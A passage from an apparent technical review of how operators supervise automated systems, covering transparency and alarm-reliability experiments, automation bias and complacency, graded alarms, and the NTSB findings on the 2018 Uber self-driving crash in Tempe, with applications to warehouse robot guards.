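Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear power plant. The first two concerned automation of individual components, including interlocks. An interlock blocks a command that would be unsafe to carry out, so it is probably the closest thing in a control room to a robot's guard.

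The new displays showed the automation's activity next to the component involved. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews responded faster, detected more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. In the first experiment, the system reported which equipment had failed but not why, and the crews' ratings of their own awareness did not improve. In the second, spoken messages also gave the reason, and the ratings rose. The equivalent in the warehouse is a message that reads "denied: person within braking distance" instead of only "denied".

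In the third experiment, a program carried out a start-up procedure for the whole plant, and separate displays showed its current step, its alerts, and its past and planned actions. This time, neither awareness nor workload improved. Crews with the displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked its condition less often than crews without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to follow the plant and the program at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

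The third experiment differed from the others in both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Skraaning and Jamieson stress the kind of automation and advise caution in applying the principle to software that acts as an independent agent. A robot with a guard has both kinds of automation. The guard resembles an interlock, and the policy, which chooses every movement, resembles the program that started up the plant.

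Where the information appears may also matter, and it is easier to change. An outline around the picker in the camera picture puts the reason where the operator is already looking. A text log at the bottom of the screen, like the one in the Rerun and Foxglove layouts, requires the operator to look away from the picture and may be more like the separate displays in the third experiment. An engineer could keep the log for investigators and show operators only the latest reason, next to the robot it concerns.

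Skraaning and colleagues expect that showing operators everything about an advanced automated system would almost certainly overload them. For learned systems that nobody fully understands, they suggest a simplified explanation that gives operators useful but limited insight. When a guard with written rules denies an action, the display can show the exact reason. An explanation of why the policy proposed driving through the closed aisle would be approximate, and the display should label it as such.

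### How a clearer display can increase wrong agreement

An operator who understands the reason for a guard's decision may still accept the decision too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system without checking it against other evidence, and better explanations can make this bias worse.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each mission, they chose between two unmanned vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. A program recommended one and was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the display also showed which conditions, such as rain, the program had taken into account and their predicted effects on each plan. With this information, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported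 a lower workload.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reviews earlier experiments with similar tasks, which had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues found that transparency helped people distinguish right from wrong advice but also made them more inclined to agree with the advice. Most of the gain came from accepting right advice more often rather than from rejecting wrong advice more often. In 2021, Bhaskara and colleagues found that participants with the more transparent display rejected wrong advice less often and were worse at telling it from right advice.

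A single accuracy figure can conceal this. The numbers below are invented and assume 75 right and 25 wrong recommendations.

| | Plain display | Display with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 75 | 69 of 75 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Correct decisions | 75 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

With the second display, people make more correct decisions but also accept four more wrong recommendations. If accepting wrong advice does five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, total harm rises from 65 to 76 units, so a company that measured only accuracy would choose the more harmful display.

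The harm also depends on which verdict is wrong. If an operator accepts a mistaken denial, a robot stands still and an order is late, but if they accept a mistaken pass, someone may be injured. Participants in the experiments had to answer every recommendation, whereas operators do not have to confirm each of the 50 passes a second. Operators accept a mistaken pass by doing nothing, which the experiments did not measure.

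People may also check a system's advice less closely when it is usually right. In a study by Gegoff and colleagues, also described in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants knew how reliable the advice was before each series of missions. More transparency helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. The researchers suspected that participants did not examine the reasons for the advice closely once they expected it to be right.

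In the warehouse, one guard can produce both situations. Nearly all its passes may be right, while only a small share of its denials may respond to a real hazard, according to the earlier calculation of false denials. An operator could come to trust the passes too much and dismiss the denials too easily. A recommendation program with a single reliability of 75% doesn't reproduce this difference between passes and denials.

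### Confidence figures and visible uncertainty

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the 67 participants who were told whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation did no better overall than the 64 who were not. Designers might hope for an improvement because this information could prompt operators to check the doubtful cases.

Participants paid attention to the confidence label. When the program was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of its wrong advice, but also more of its right advice. The label changed how willing they were to agree without improving their decisions overall. It might still be useful if one type of error is much worse than the other. A label that makes operators more suspicious of passes could prevent injuries but cause some unnecessary stops, and nobody could justify that trade-off using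 overall accuracy.

McGuirl and Sarter found a similar trade-off in a 2006 experiment with pilots on in-flight icing. Pilots who saw a graph of an automated aid's confidence in its current advice were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. However, many reported that they always disagreed with the aid when its confidence was low, even though its advice could still be right. Bartlett and McCarley tried several formats, including percentages and odds such as 39 to 1, in a task where people used an automated aid to judge whether a picture contained more blue or orange dots. None of the formats improved people's use of the aid.

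All these figures concern confidence in the final advice. A display can instead show which part of the situation is uncertain, such as how fog will affect a vehicle's speed. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that this information has sometimes helped when combined with other kinds of transparency. For the operator of a warehouse robot, a shaded area on the map labelled "lidar blocked here" would be more useful than "confidence 60%" because it shows where to look. These results give some support to Kim and colleagues' objection to single scores, though none of the experiments compared the two warehouse displays directly.

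People may not like a display that shows uncertainty, even if it helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) tested a screen for managing unmanned vehicles. When the screen showed uncertainty, usability appeared to fall but performance improved. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that adding uncertainty did not raise trust any further. A display of a system's weak points should sometimes lower trust, so this is not necessarily a defect. A company that chose a screen based on operators' preferences might remove the most useful part.

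### Getting operators to check

Telling people to be careful, the simplest remedy for automation bias, did not make their decisions more accurate in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*. When participants trusted the program too much or too little, the researchers told them to take their time and check the display carefully. Only a more transparent display made their decisions more accurate.

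In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), participants checked the program more and rejected wrong advice more often when the stakes were high. Greater transparency reduced this checking and saved time but did not improve accuracy. The researchers count the reduction as a benefit, which it is if the screen already shows the evidence people would have looked for. But if the guard has missed a person, only the camera picture shows the error, and an operator who checks it less often is more likely to miss the person too.

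Engineers could show the evidence beside each safety decision in a form that lets operators see when the decision is wrong. If the safety system mistakes a shadow for a person, the message "person detected" sounds convincing, but an outline drawn around the shadow reveals the mistake at a glance. The outline takes almost no time to read, but it helps only with false detections. If the system misses a person, no outline appears, and an operator used to looking for outlines may overlook that person too.

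Another possibility is to have the operator judge before seeing the guard's reason. After the guard stops the robot, the screen could show the camera and lidar data for a few seconds and prompt the operator to say whether anyone is in the way. The reason would then appear, too late to influence that first judgement, and any disagreement would give the operator a specific point to check. This suits only decisions that can wait, because the guard must stop the robot without waiting for the operator.

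If judging first takes an extra ten seconds per alarm, it adds about 27 minutes to a shift with 160 alarms, the number in the earlier example of 40 robots. Operators could save much of that time by judging first only when they want to override the guard or restart a robot near people. None of the vehicle experiments tested judging first, so its benefit for robot supervisors is an assumption.

Time pressure could undo the gain from a more transparent display. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide on each recommendation. With 12 seconds, they used the recommendations less accurately and found the work harder. A more transparent display improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from time pressure. The number of robots may also matter, because an operator with more robots to watch has less time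 for each. If a manager adds robots because the new display is clearer, operators may not have enough time to read it.

Operators can get some of the explanation before their shift. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told participants in a simulated ship-avoidance task which factors an imperfect decision aid used. Participants then followed its advice more often and performed better. Instructions for a guard should also cover what the guard doesn't check. An operator who knows that DAM has no built-in way to detect people would have a reason to look at the camera even when every bar is green.

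### Five experts and a robot's reasoning

Most of these experiments tested advice about vehicles, but Wang, Deigmoeller and colleagues (2023) built a screen that shows how a household robot in a simulator arrives at its answers and actions (*A User Interface for Sense-making of the Reasoning Process*). The robot uses a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts such as "juice is a drink". The user types a question or command and can then switch between the robot's camera view, a 3D map and a diagram of the functions and facts the robot used.

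Five robotics experts, all men aged 35 to 45, used the interface in their daily work for three weeks. One asked the robot where to find something to eat, and its answer included a fork. He followed the links in the diagram and found that the graph connected "fork" with "eat". He deleted the link, and the robot stopped offering forks. Another asked the robot to move a key and then found that the robot listed the key in two places, because the software had duplicated the object when its position changed. Three users found functions that did not return the correct output.

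These tasks suit an investigator who has time to follow a chain of links. The experts complained that the diagram became chaotic when it contained many facts, and they wanted to switch between views less often. They also asked for a way to undo deletions, because a user could accidentally remove the wrong link. An operator dealing with a robot stopped in an aisle would have more trouble with such a diagram, and a button that immediately deleted the robot's knowledge would be dangerous.

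The study had no comparison group, so Wang and colleagues cannot say how many of these faults the experts would have found with their old tools, or how quickly. The robot also reasoned in explicit steps that software could draw, whereas a policy that turns camera images directly into speeds has no such steps. The method would be easier to apply to a guard, whose rule, measurement and limit already form a short chain.

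### Hector UI in rescue competitions

Fabian and von Stryk (2023) describe Hector UI, an open-source interface designed for both operators and developers of rescue and inspection robots. Their group at the Technical University of Darmstadt has used it with wheeled, tracked and walking robots. It combines a large 3D view with two camera images, the robot's condition and its current task. Developers can add cameras and commands, and the operator's version hides the advanced settings.

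Several features address problems that also arise with warehouse robots. Each camera picture shows its frame rate and delay in the corner, so an operator can notice when the picture of an empty aisle is old. The whole interface is blue when the robot is autonomous and orange when the operator is driving it. Sensor readings turn orange or red as they become dangerous, and red readings also grow slightly. The screen has an emergency stop button, but Fabian and von Stryk recommend it only for non-critical situations because its signal travels over an ordinary network and may not arrive. The design they describe includes neither a history of guard decisions nor an overall risk score.

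Teams using Hector UI or its predecessor won the ARGOS Challenge for oil and gas inspection robots in 2017 and a plant inspection contest at the World Robot Summit in 2018. Emergency workers also used the interface after a fire in a residential complex in Essen in 2022. People can therefore work with it under pressure, but we can't tell how much the interface contributed because the teams also had different robots, software and operators. Fabian and von Stryk note that competition time limits encourage risky manoeuvres and make operators pay less attention to functions that would keep the robot from tipping over.

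The developers' account of mistakes is more informative than the prizes. Several times, an operator thought the gamepad was controlling the arm when it was still driving the robot, which then bumped into things. Psychologists call this a mode error. The developers then added a separate mode for the arm with its own colour scheme, but they do not report whether the errors became less common. DAM's "monitor" mode could cause a more serious mode error, because an operator may believe that the guard is blocking dangerous commands when it is only recording them. Changing the colour of the whole screen in that mode would be a sensible precaution and easy to test.

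Operators also needed different views for different places. On the mostly flat floor of a nuclear plant, they could judge from the 3D view whether the robot would fit through a doorway. On rough ground, they trusted the 3D view less because they could not easily tell whether the robot's displayed position matched its real one. Fabian and von Stryk expect that in urgent situations, depth information inside the camera picture will help more than a separate 3D view, because an operator may be unable to watch both. Their expectation is based on experience, not a controlled comparison, but it agrees with van de Merwe and colleagues' explanation of why the nuclear crews had difficulty with separate displays.

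### What a direct test would need

None of the experiments described here combined a guard's denials, a risk score and sensor streams on one screen. The vehicle experiments tested written and graphical reasons, but participants had no video that could reveal a false reason. The nuclear experiments used expert crews and a realistic plant, but did not involve a learned policy. Hector UI's operators had live sensor data from real robots, but nobody compared their performance with and without particular parts of the screen.

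The effect of the warehouse display on operators therefore remains uncertain. A risk score might direct their attention to a robot in danger, or they might watch the score instead of the camera. A state lane might help them notice repeated clamps, but a long green band might also reassure them when the guard has failed to detect a person. The sensor streams might expose the guard's errors, but only if operators look at them while nothing on the display is red.

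A direct test could show one group of operators only the verdict and the camera picture, and show other groups the reason, the score or both as well. The researchers would need to include false denials, missed people and old camera pictures, and record whether the operators noticed each error and how long they took. They would also have to decide how often the guard should be wrong. The 2024 vehicle experiment used a reliability of 75%, partly to collect enough data, so each participant saw about 50 wrong recommendations. If the guard were wrong only once in 500 verdicts, each participant would need 25,000 trials to see that many errors.

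Researchers could instead give each participant one serious error late in a long, otherwise uneventful session. Suppose 60% of operators notice the error with the simpler display and 75% with the fuller one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 150 people per group. The total of 300 is more than in any of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed.

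## What experiments show about false, missed and graded alarms

Suppose the operator's screen sounds an alarm whenever the guard stops a warehouse robot. The operator looks into the aisle when the alarm sounds and works on something else while it is silent. In papers from 2001 and 2004, the psychologist Meyer called acting on an alarm "compliance" and taking no action while it is silent "reliance".

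False alarms should damage compliance, and missed hazards should damage reliance. After many false alarms, an operator has reason to respond slowly or to restart the robot without looking, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. After missed hazards, the operator has reason to keep watching the camera even when no alarm sounds, and to do less other work. Compliance should therefore depend on the share of alarms that signal a real hazard (their predictive value), and reliance on the share of silent periods without a hazard.

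An engineer who lowers an alarm's threshold accepts more false alarms to avoid misses. If false alarms weaken only compliance, operators respond less readily when the alarm sounds but can still turn their attention elsewhere while it is silent. If false alarms also weaken reliance, operators are less able to do that.

### Two aids with 60% reliability

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge lower on the screen. Participants had to work out the gauge's value, compare it with a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds, and press a key if the value left the range, as it did in half of the 80 trials.

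One group had no aid, and the other three had one that gave spoken alerts. The groups with an imperfect aid knew which kind of error to expect. Accuracy in the table is d′, which rises when people detect more failures or report fewer false ones.

| Group | True / false alarms | Correct silences / missed failures | Accuracy (d′) | Time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
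| Perfect aid | 40 / 0 | 40 / 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Aid prone to false alarms | 40 / 32 | 8 / 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Aid prone to misses | 8 / 0 | 40 / 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Misses had the effect that Meyer's distinction predicts. Participants with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms in 0.37 s, about as fast as those with the perfect aid. But they steered worse while it was silent, because they were also watching the gauge.

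False alarms harmed performance more than predicted. Participants who received them took 1.69 s to respond to true alarms, which suggests that they checked the gauge first, yet they still accepted 35% of the false ones. They also steered worse when the alarm was silent, although their alarm never missed a failure. Their average steering error was 243, compared with 182 in the group with misses and 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance, since each group had only eight people.

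Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. The alarms may also have been distracting. Or participants may have read the gauge in advance, because an alarm sounded in nine out of ten trials, always 5 to 12 seconds after the start. The researchers point out that such preparation should have made decisions faster, not slower. If preparation did play a part, the result would apply less well to a robot whose alarm follows an hour of silence.

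Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked while they flew a simulated drone with similar aids (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). When false alarms were frequent, people looked more at the gauges and less at their other tasks, which also suggests that they relied less on the aids.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), however, in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance in four experiments with 256 participants. But they had not designed the experiments to detect such an effect, and the systems whose alarms were most often wrong were also the most reliable when silent. False alarms about one robot could therefore still make an operator watch it too closely and neglect the others.

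### Why 70% reliability is not enough for rare hazards

In a 2007 synthesis of the literature, Wickens and Dixon estimated that people do better without an aid when its reliability falls below about 70%. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people's dependence on an aid may also vary with how obvious its errors are, and misses and false alarms affect that dependence differently.

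The results for the two 60%-reliable aids only partly fit the 70% estimate. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid were less accurate than those with no aid and took more than twice as long to report a failure. Those with the miss-prone aid did not do significantly worse at this task than those with no aid. Equally reliable aids can therefore affect performance quite differently.

For rare hazards, the figure is even less informative. Reliability is the share of all cases that the aid judges correctly, and nearly all cases are safe. Suppose two of 1,000 robot tasks involve a hazard:

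| Alarm | Reliability | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Never sounds | 99.8% | None |
| Catches both hazards, with 20 false alarms | 98% | 2 of 22 |
| Judges 70% of hazards and 70% of safe tasks correctly | 70% | 1 or 2 of about 300 |

The first alarm is almost perfectly reliable but useless. The third meets the 70% limit, but an operator would have to check about 300 alarms to find one or two hazards. If half of the tasks were hazardous, like half of the trials in the gauge experiment, 70% of its alarms would be real.

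The limit also depends on how well people perform without an alarm. The unaided students read a single gauge and made few errors. An operator responsible for 40 robots cannot watch them all, so even a poor alarm might be better than none. A company could test this by comparing operators with and without the alarm, using the number of robots they will supervise on the job.

### Constant reliability and complacency

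An aid that works well most of the time can make people worse at monitoring. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the aircraft's systems. When the program missed a fault, they had to detect it themselves. The share of faults that the program caught stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant program were substantially worse than the others at detecting the faults it missed.

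*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on a trial of this design with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The program caught 14 of them at its high reliability level and 9 at its low level. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault on a meter. The group with alternating reliability was soon finding more than 80% of the missed faults, while the constant-reliability group's rate remained low. The researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant-reliability group then improved but did not catch up.

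People whose program always caught 9 of 16 faults did no better than those whose program always caught 14. The researchers attribute this to people forming a fixed opinion of a program early on and no longer questioning it if its behaviour doesn't change. But each constant level had only about six people, so a real difference between the levels could easily have failed to show up in the results.

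The green light is like the green band that a state lane shows when the guard has failed to detect a person. In the 1993 experiments, people whose only task was monitoring detected faults very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied. The risk of overlooking a guard's failure is therefore greatest when the guard is consistently good and the operator has other work to do.

Making a guard less reliable from time to time would be dangerous. Engineers could instead add simulated missed hazards to a training display at irregular intervals, though none of these trials tested that. It is also unclear how the results apply to a more reliable guard, because participants encountered at least two missed faults every ten minutes, whereas a warehouse operator might go weeks without one. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also occur at reliabilities between 99 and 100%,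 which would fit its explanation but goes beyond its data.

### Two, three or four levels of warning

A two-level alarm makes the same sound for a near-certain hazard and for a slight suspicion. A graded alarm separates them, for example with yellow for "possible" and red for "probable". In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this idea with people who performed a tracking task and also decided whether four numbers on a display indicated a signal. A simulated monitor alerted them to how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that graded alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily demanding more of it.

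*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) found that people who are told how likely an alarm is to be true may respond to fewer alarms but are more likely to choose the true ones. This benefit was especially noticeable when workload was high.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared alarm systems with two, three and four levels. The 44 participants, all students, did arithmetic for a simulated chemical plant and decided whether to repair containers of its product, which they could not inspect. Of every 100 containers, 30 were defective. The three systems distinguished good containers from defective ones equally well, and each gave 68 alerts, but they divided those alerts differently.

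| System | Alert | Number | Share that were real | Number participants acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Participants made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of defective containers they missed did not differ significantly between the systems.

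The table helps to explain this. Participants with three levels ignored 40 yellow warnings, of which about 12 (29%) concerned defective containers. Those with two levels ignored 30 red alerts, of which about 13 would have concerned defective containers. The yellow label made it reasonable to ignore a warning, but many of the ignored warnings were real. That is a serious drawback if yellow means "a person may be near the robot".

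People given four alarm levels acted on nearly all the red alerts and most of the amber ones but treated yellow almost like green. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that they may have responded as if there were only two levels. If so, a two-level alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

### A continuous risk line

A risk score drawn as a line has many more levels than a coloured alarm, but the operator still has to decide whether to look at a robot. If people reduce four alarm colours to two, they may well do the same with a line by choosing a score above which they react. No one could review that threshold, because it would exist only in the operator's head. One operator might react at 0.6 and a colleague on the next shift at 0.8. In the earlier invented example, a hazard followed 8% of the scores near 0.6 and 25% of those near 0.8, so the two operators would be accepting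 very different risks without knowing it.

The graded-alarm experiments used distinct levels, so they don't show whether people would respond the same way to a line graph of risk. A graph shows whether risk is rising or falling, which could help an operator choose between two robots. But it makes no sound, so operators have to watch it, and a rise would be easy to miss on a screen with 40 graphs.

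It would therefore make sense to keep the alarm threshold fixed and show the line once the alarm has drawn the operator's attention. The threshold would be the same on every shift, and an investigator could find it in the recording.

### Looking at the raw data first

A display that combines safety decisions with camera and lidar data lets the operator check an alarm before acting on it. Manzey and colleagues tested how much checking helps, using an earlier version of the chemical plant task. In every group, the alarm sounded for 80% of defective containers and 40% of good ones. Only the share of defective containers differed between groups, ranging from about 5% to 82%, so the share of alarms that were real ranged from 10% to 90%.

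In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was real. They eventually acted on about 16% of alarms when only 10% were real, and on almost all alarms when 70% or more were real. The alarm was equally good in both cases, so a company cannot assume that operators in a quiet warehouse will respond to an alarm as operators did in a busy one.

Of the 35 participants for whom half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 acted on some, and three acted on nearly all. Ignoring every alarm was the best choice when fewer than half were real, because participants lost two points for either a missed defect or an unnecessary repair. If missing a hazard were 20 times as bad as responding unnecessarily, responding would be the better choice whenever more than one alarm in 21 was real.

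In the second experiment, 80 other students could open an always-accurate heat image of the container. Checking it took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do their arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, most participants checked most of them, and 98% of their decisions after an alarm were correct, compared with 90% if they had ignored every alarm.

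When 70% of alarms were real, only 82% of decisions were correct, because people more often acted on alarms without checking them. So participants were more willing to risk an unnecessary repair than a missed defect, although both lost them the same number of points. Manzey and colleagues call frequently checking alarms that are mostly false "over-checking" because it takes time from other work, but such checking would be desirable when an operator is deciding whether to restart a robot near people.

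In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were real, participants completed about 61 orders on average in the arithmetic task, 19% fewer than the 75 in the first experiment. In the third experiment, a complete check took about 14 seconds. The 60 participants checked somewhat less often, but only three ignored more than 80% of the alarms.

### What workload did to checking

In the fourth experiment, checking again took about eight seconds, but 60 new participants also had to operate the plant's coolant valves. The extra task changed behaviour more than the longer check had.

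| Share of alarms that were real | Most common response, no raw data | Raw data and one other task | Raw data and two other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Varied between people | Check | Check |
| 50% | Varied between people | Check | Check |
| 70% | Act at once | Check | Act at once |
| 90% | Act at once | Act at once | Act at once |

When participants also had two other tasks to do, the cry-wolf effect returned when 90% of alarms were false, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90% of them. Most alarms about rare hazards are likely to be false, so a camera picture beside the alarm may protect against the effect only while the operator has time to look at it. With the 160 alarms per shift assumed earlier, checking each one for 8 to 14 seconds would take 21 to 37 minutes per shift. That is manageable if the alarms are spread out,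 but several robots may stop at once when the aisles are busy and the operator has the most other work.

Checking alarms probably worked better in these experiments than it would with real robots. The heat image was never wrong, whereas a camera picture may be old or a rack may hide the person. Each block of 100 containers lasted about 13 minutes, and complacency in the flight simulator appeared only after 20. Students who diligently checked false alarms for that long might not keep it up for months. But they risked only points worth small sums of money, and trained operators who know that someone could be hurt might check more.

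Participants also knew their alarm unusually well, because they practised on 100 containers with a buzzer after each mistake and the researchers then told them the exact error rates. Operators have to estimate an alarm's error rates from experience. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how well people do this when their exposure to a system and the visibility of its errors vary. A robot's operator can see an unnecessary stop in an empty aisle, but may never learn that the guard missed someone who stepped aside in time.

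Extra tasks also made participants check less often while the alarm was silent, which is when an operator would have to notice a person the guard had missed. When silence was correct 93% of the time, participants checked about 40% of silent cases with one other task, but only about 9% with two. When silence was correct 98% of the time, participants with one other task checked almost none. In a warehouse with two hazards per shift, silence would be correct far more than 98% of the time even with a mediocre guard, so operators would probably almost never look at the camera unless an alarm sounded.

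## What accident reports and field records show

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo testing self-driving software developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down, and the car did not warn her until 0.2 seconds before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, obtained the car's sensor data, its video and the contents of its display, so its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is unusually good evidence of which information an operator could see and which was only in the recording.

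### Tempe: the last 5.6 seconds

The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path partly from its earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded those positions. It treated any object labelled "other" as stationary. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

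The car was travelling at about 72 km/h, or 20 m/s.

| Seconds before impact | What the recording shows | What the operator could see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle, outside the car's path | A clear line of sight to her, 107 m ahead, from a curve in the road |
| 5.2 | Lidar classifies her as "other", standing still | The same |
| 4.2 | "Vehicle", standing still | The same |
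| 3.9 | "Vehicle", driving along the next lane | The car leaves the curve; she is 74 m ahead, where a driver would normally look |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changes several times between "vehicle" and "other" | She is walking towards the car's lane |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle", standing still, then riding along the next lane | The same |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round her | No warning |
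| 1.2 | "Bicycle", directly in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes | No warning |
| 0.2 | The software plans a gentle slowdown | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The car is travelling at 63 km/h | The operator turns the wheel |

A tablet on the centre console showed the route and the car's movement but not the changing classifications, so an operator who looked at it would still not have known that the software was tracking something it could not identify. An investigator can see the changing classifications immediately in the recording. A state lane for the object's label would have changed colour repeatedly, while a lane for the guard would have stayed green until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

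### The second without braking

The software treated a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard again and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over in that second, but the car gave no sound or light to alert her that it had begun. Uber said it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

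After that second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently. Engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when the lost second began. Under the software's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, so braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 km/h to roughly 50 or 55 km/h. Without those limits, the car could have stopped in about 21 m at the deceleration police calculated for that road, 0.92 g. A full emergency stop begun 1.2 seconds before the impact might therefore just have prevented the collision, but the software's limits ruled it out even without the delay.

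An alert at the start of that second would have done little to help a human driver, because someone who needed one second to react would have reached the brake 0.2 seconds before the impact, with less than 4 m left. A useful warning would have had to come earlier, when the software had not yet identified the pedestrian as a hazard.

Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic brakes. Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact. By the same arithmetic as above, a driver who braked hard one second after the warning would have stopped about 7 m short of the pedestrian. The automatic brakes alone avoided her in 17 of 20 simulated variations of her walk and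 cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

Volvo assumed in its simulations that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom repeated the scene on a closed course with a moving dummy. The standard car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

### The operator's phone and the company's tablet

The NTSB gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. Her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. For 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she was looking down towards where she had put the phone. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car hit the pedestrian a lap later. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it.

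The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction at that time. This discrepancy is a good reason to record what an operator's display shows and what the operator does with it.

An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death without a better display. NTSB estimates that a driver who noticed the pedestrian when the car left the curve had 1.9 seconds to start braking fully. This may be slightly low, because NTSB appears to have subtracted the time needed to stop from the time to impact at constant speed, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. A calculation based on stopping distance gives about 2.6 seconds.

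Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made it easier to note events, and on that basis gave both jobs to one person. The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified the work, but found that removing the second person increased the demands on the one who remained and took away a safeguard.

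The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training. Investigators regard such long distraction as a typical effect of complacency, which is what one would expect from the flight-simulator experiments. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. When it examined recordings between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched this operator's recordings before the crash.

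Other factors in the crash had nothing to do with the display. The pedestrian crossed where there was no crosswalk, drugs may have impaired her judgement, and Arizona did little to oversee the testing of automated cars. The software's failure to predict her path mattered more than anything missing from the tablet. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This suggests that there was enough time to react, although the simulation was the company's own.

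The display therefore played a limited part in the accident. The tablet did not show that the system was uncertain about the object, the car gave no signal when it suppressed braking, and the only alert came too late. If the tablet had shown the changing labels, an operator reading "vehicle, other, vehicle" would have been looking away from the road, where the pedestrian was plainly visible. A sound that directed the operator's eyes to the road would have been more useful, provided it did not go off at every unidentified object. Nobody has published how often unidentified objects would have set it off.

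Uber removed the one-second delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, so its original worry about false alarms may still have been justified at 72 km/h.

### What a remote operator would have seen

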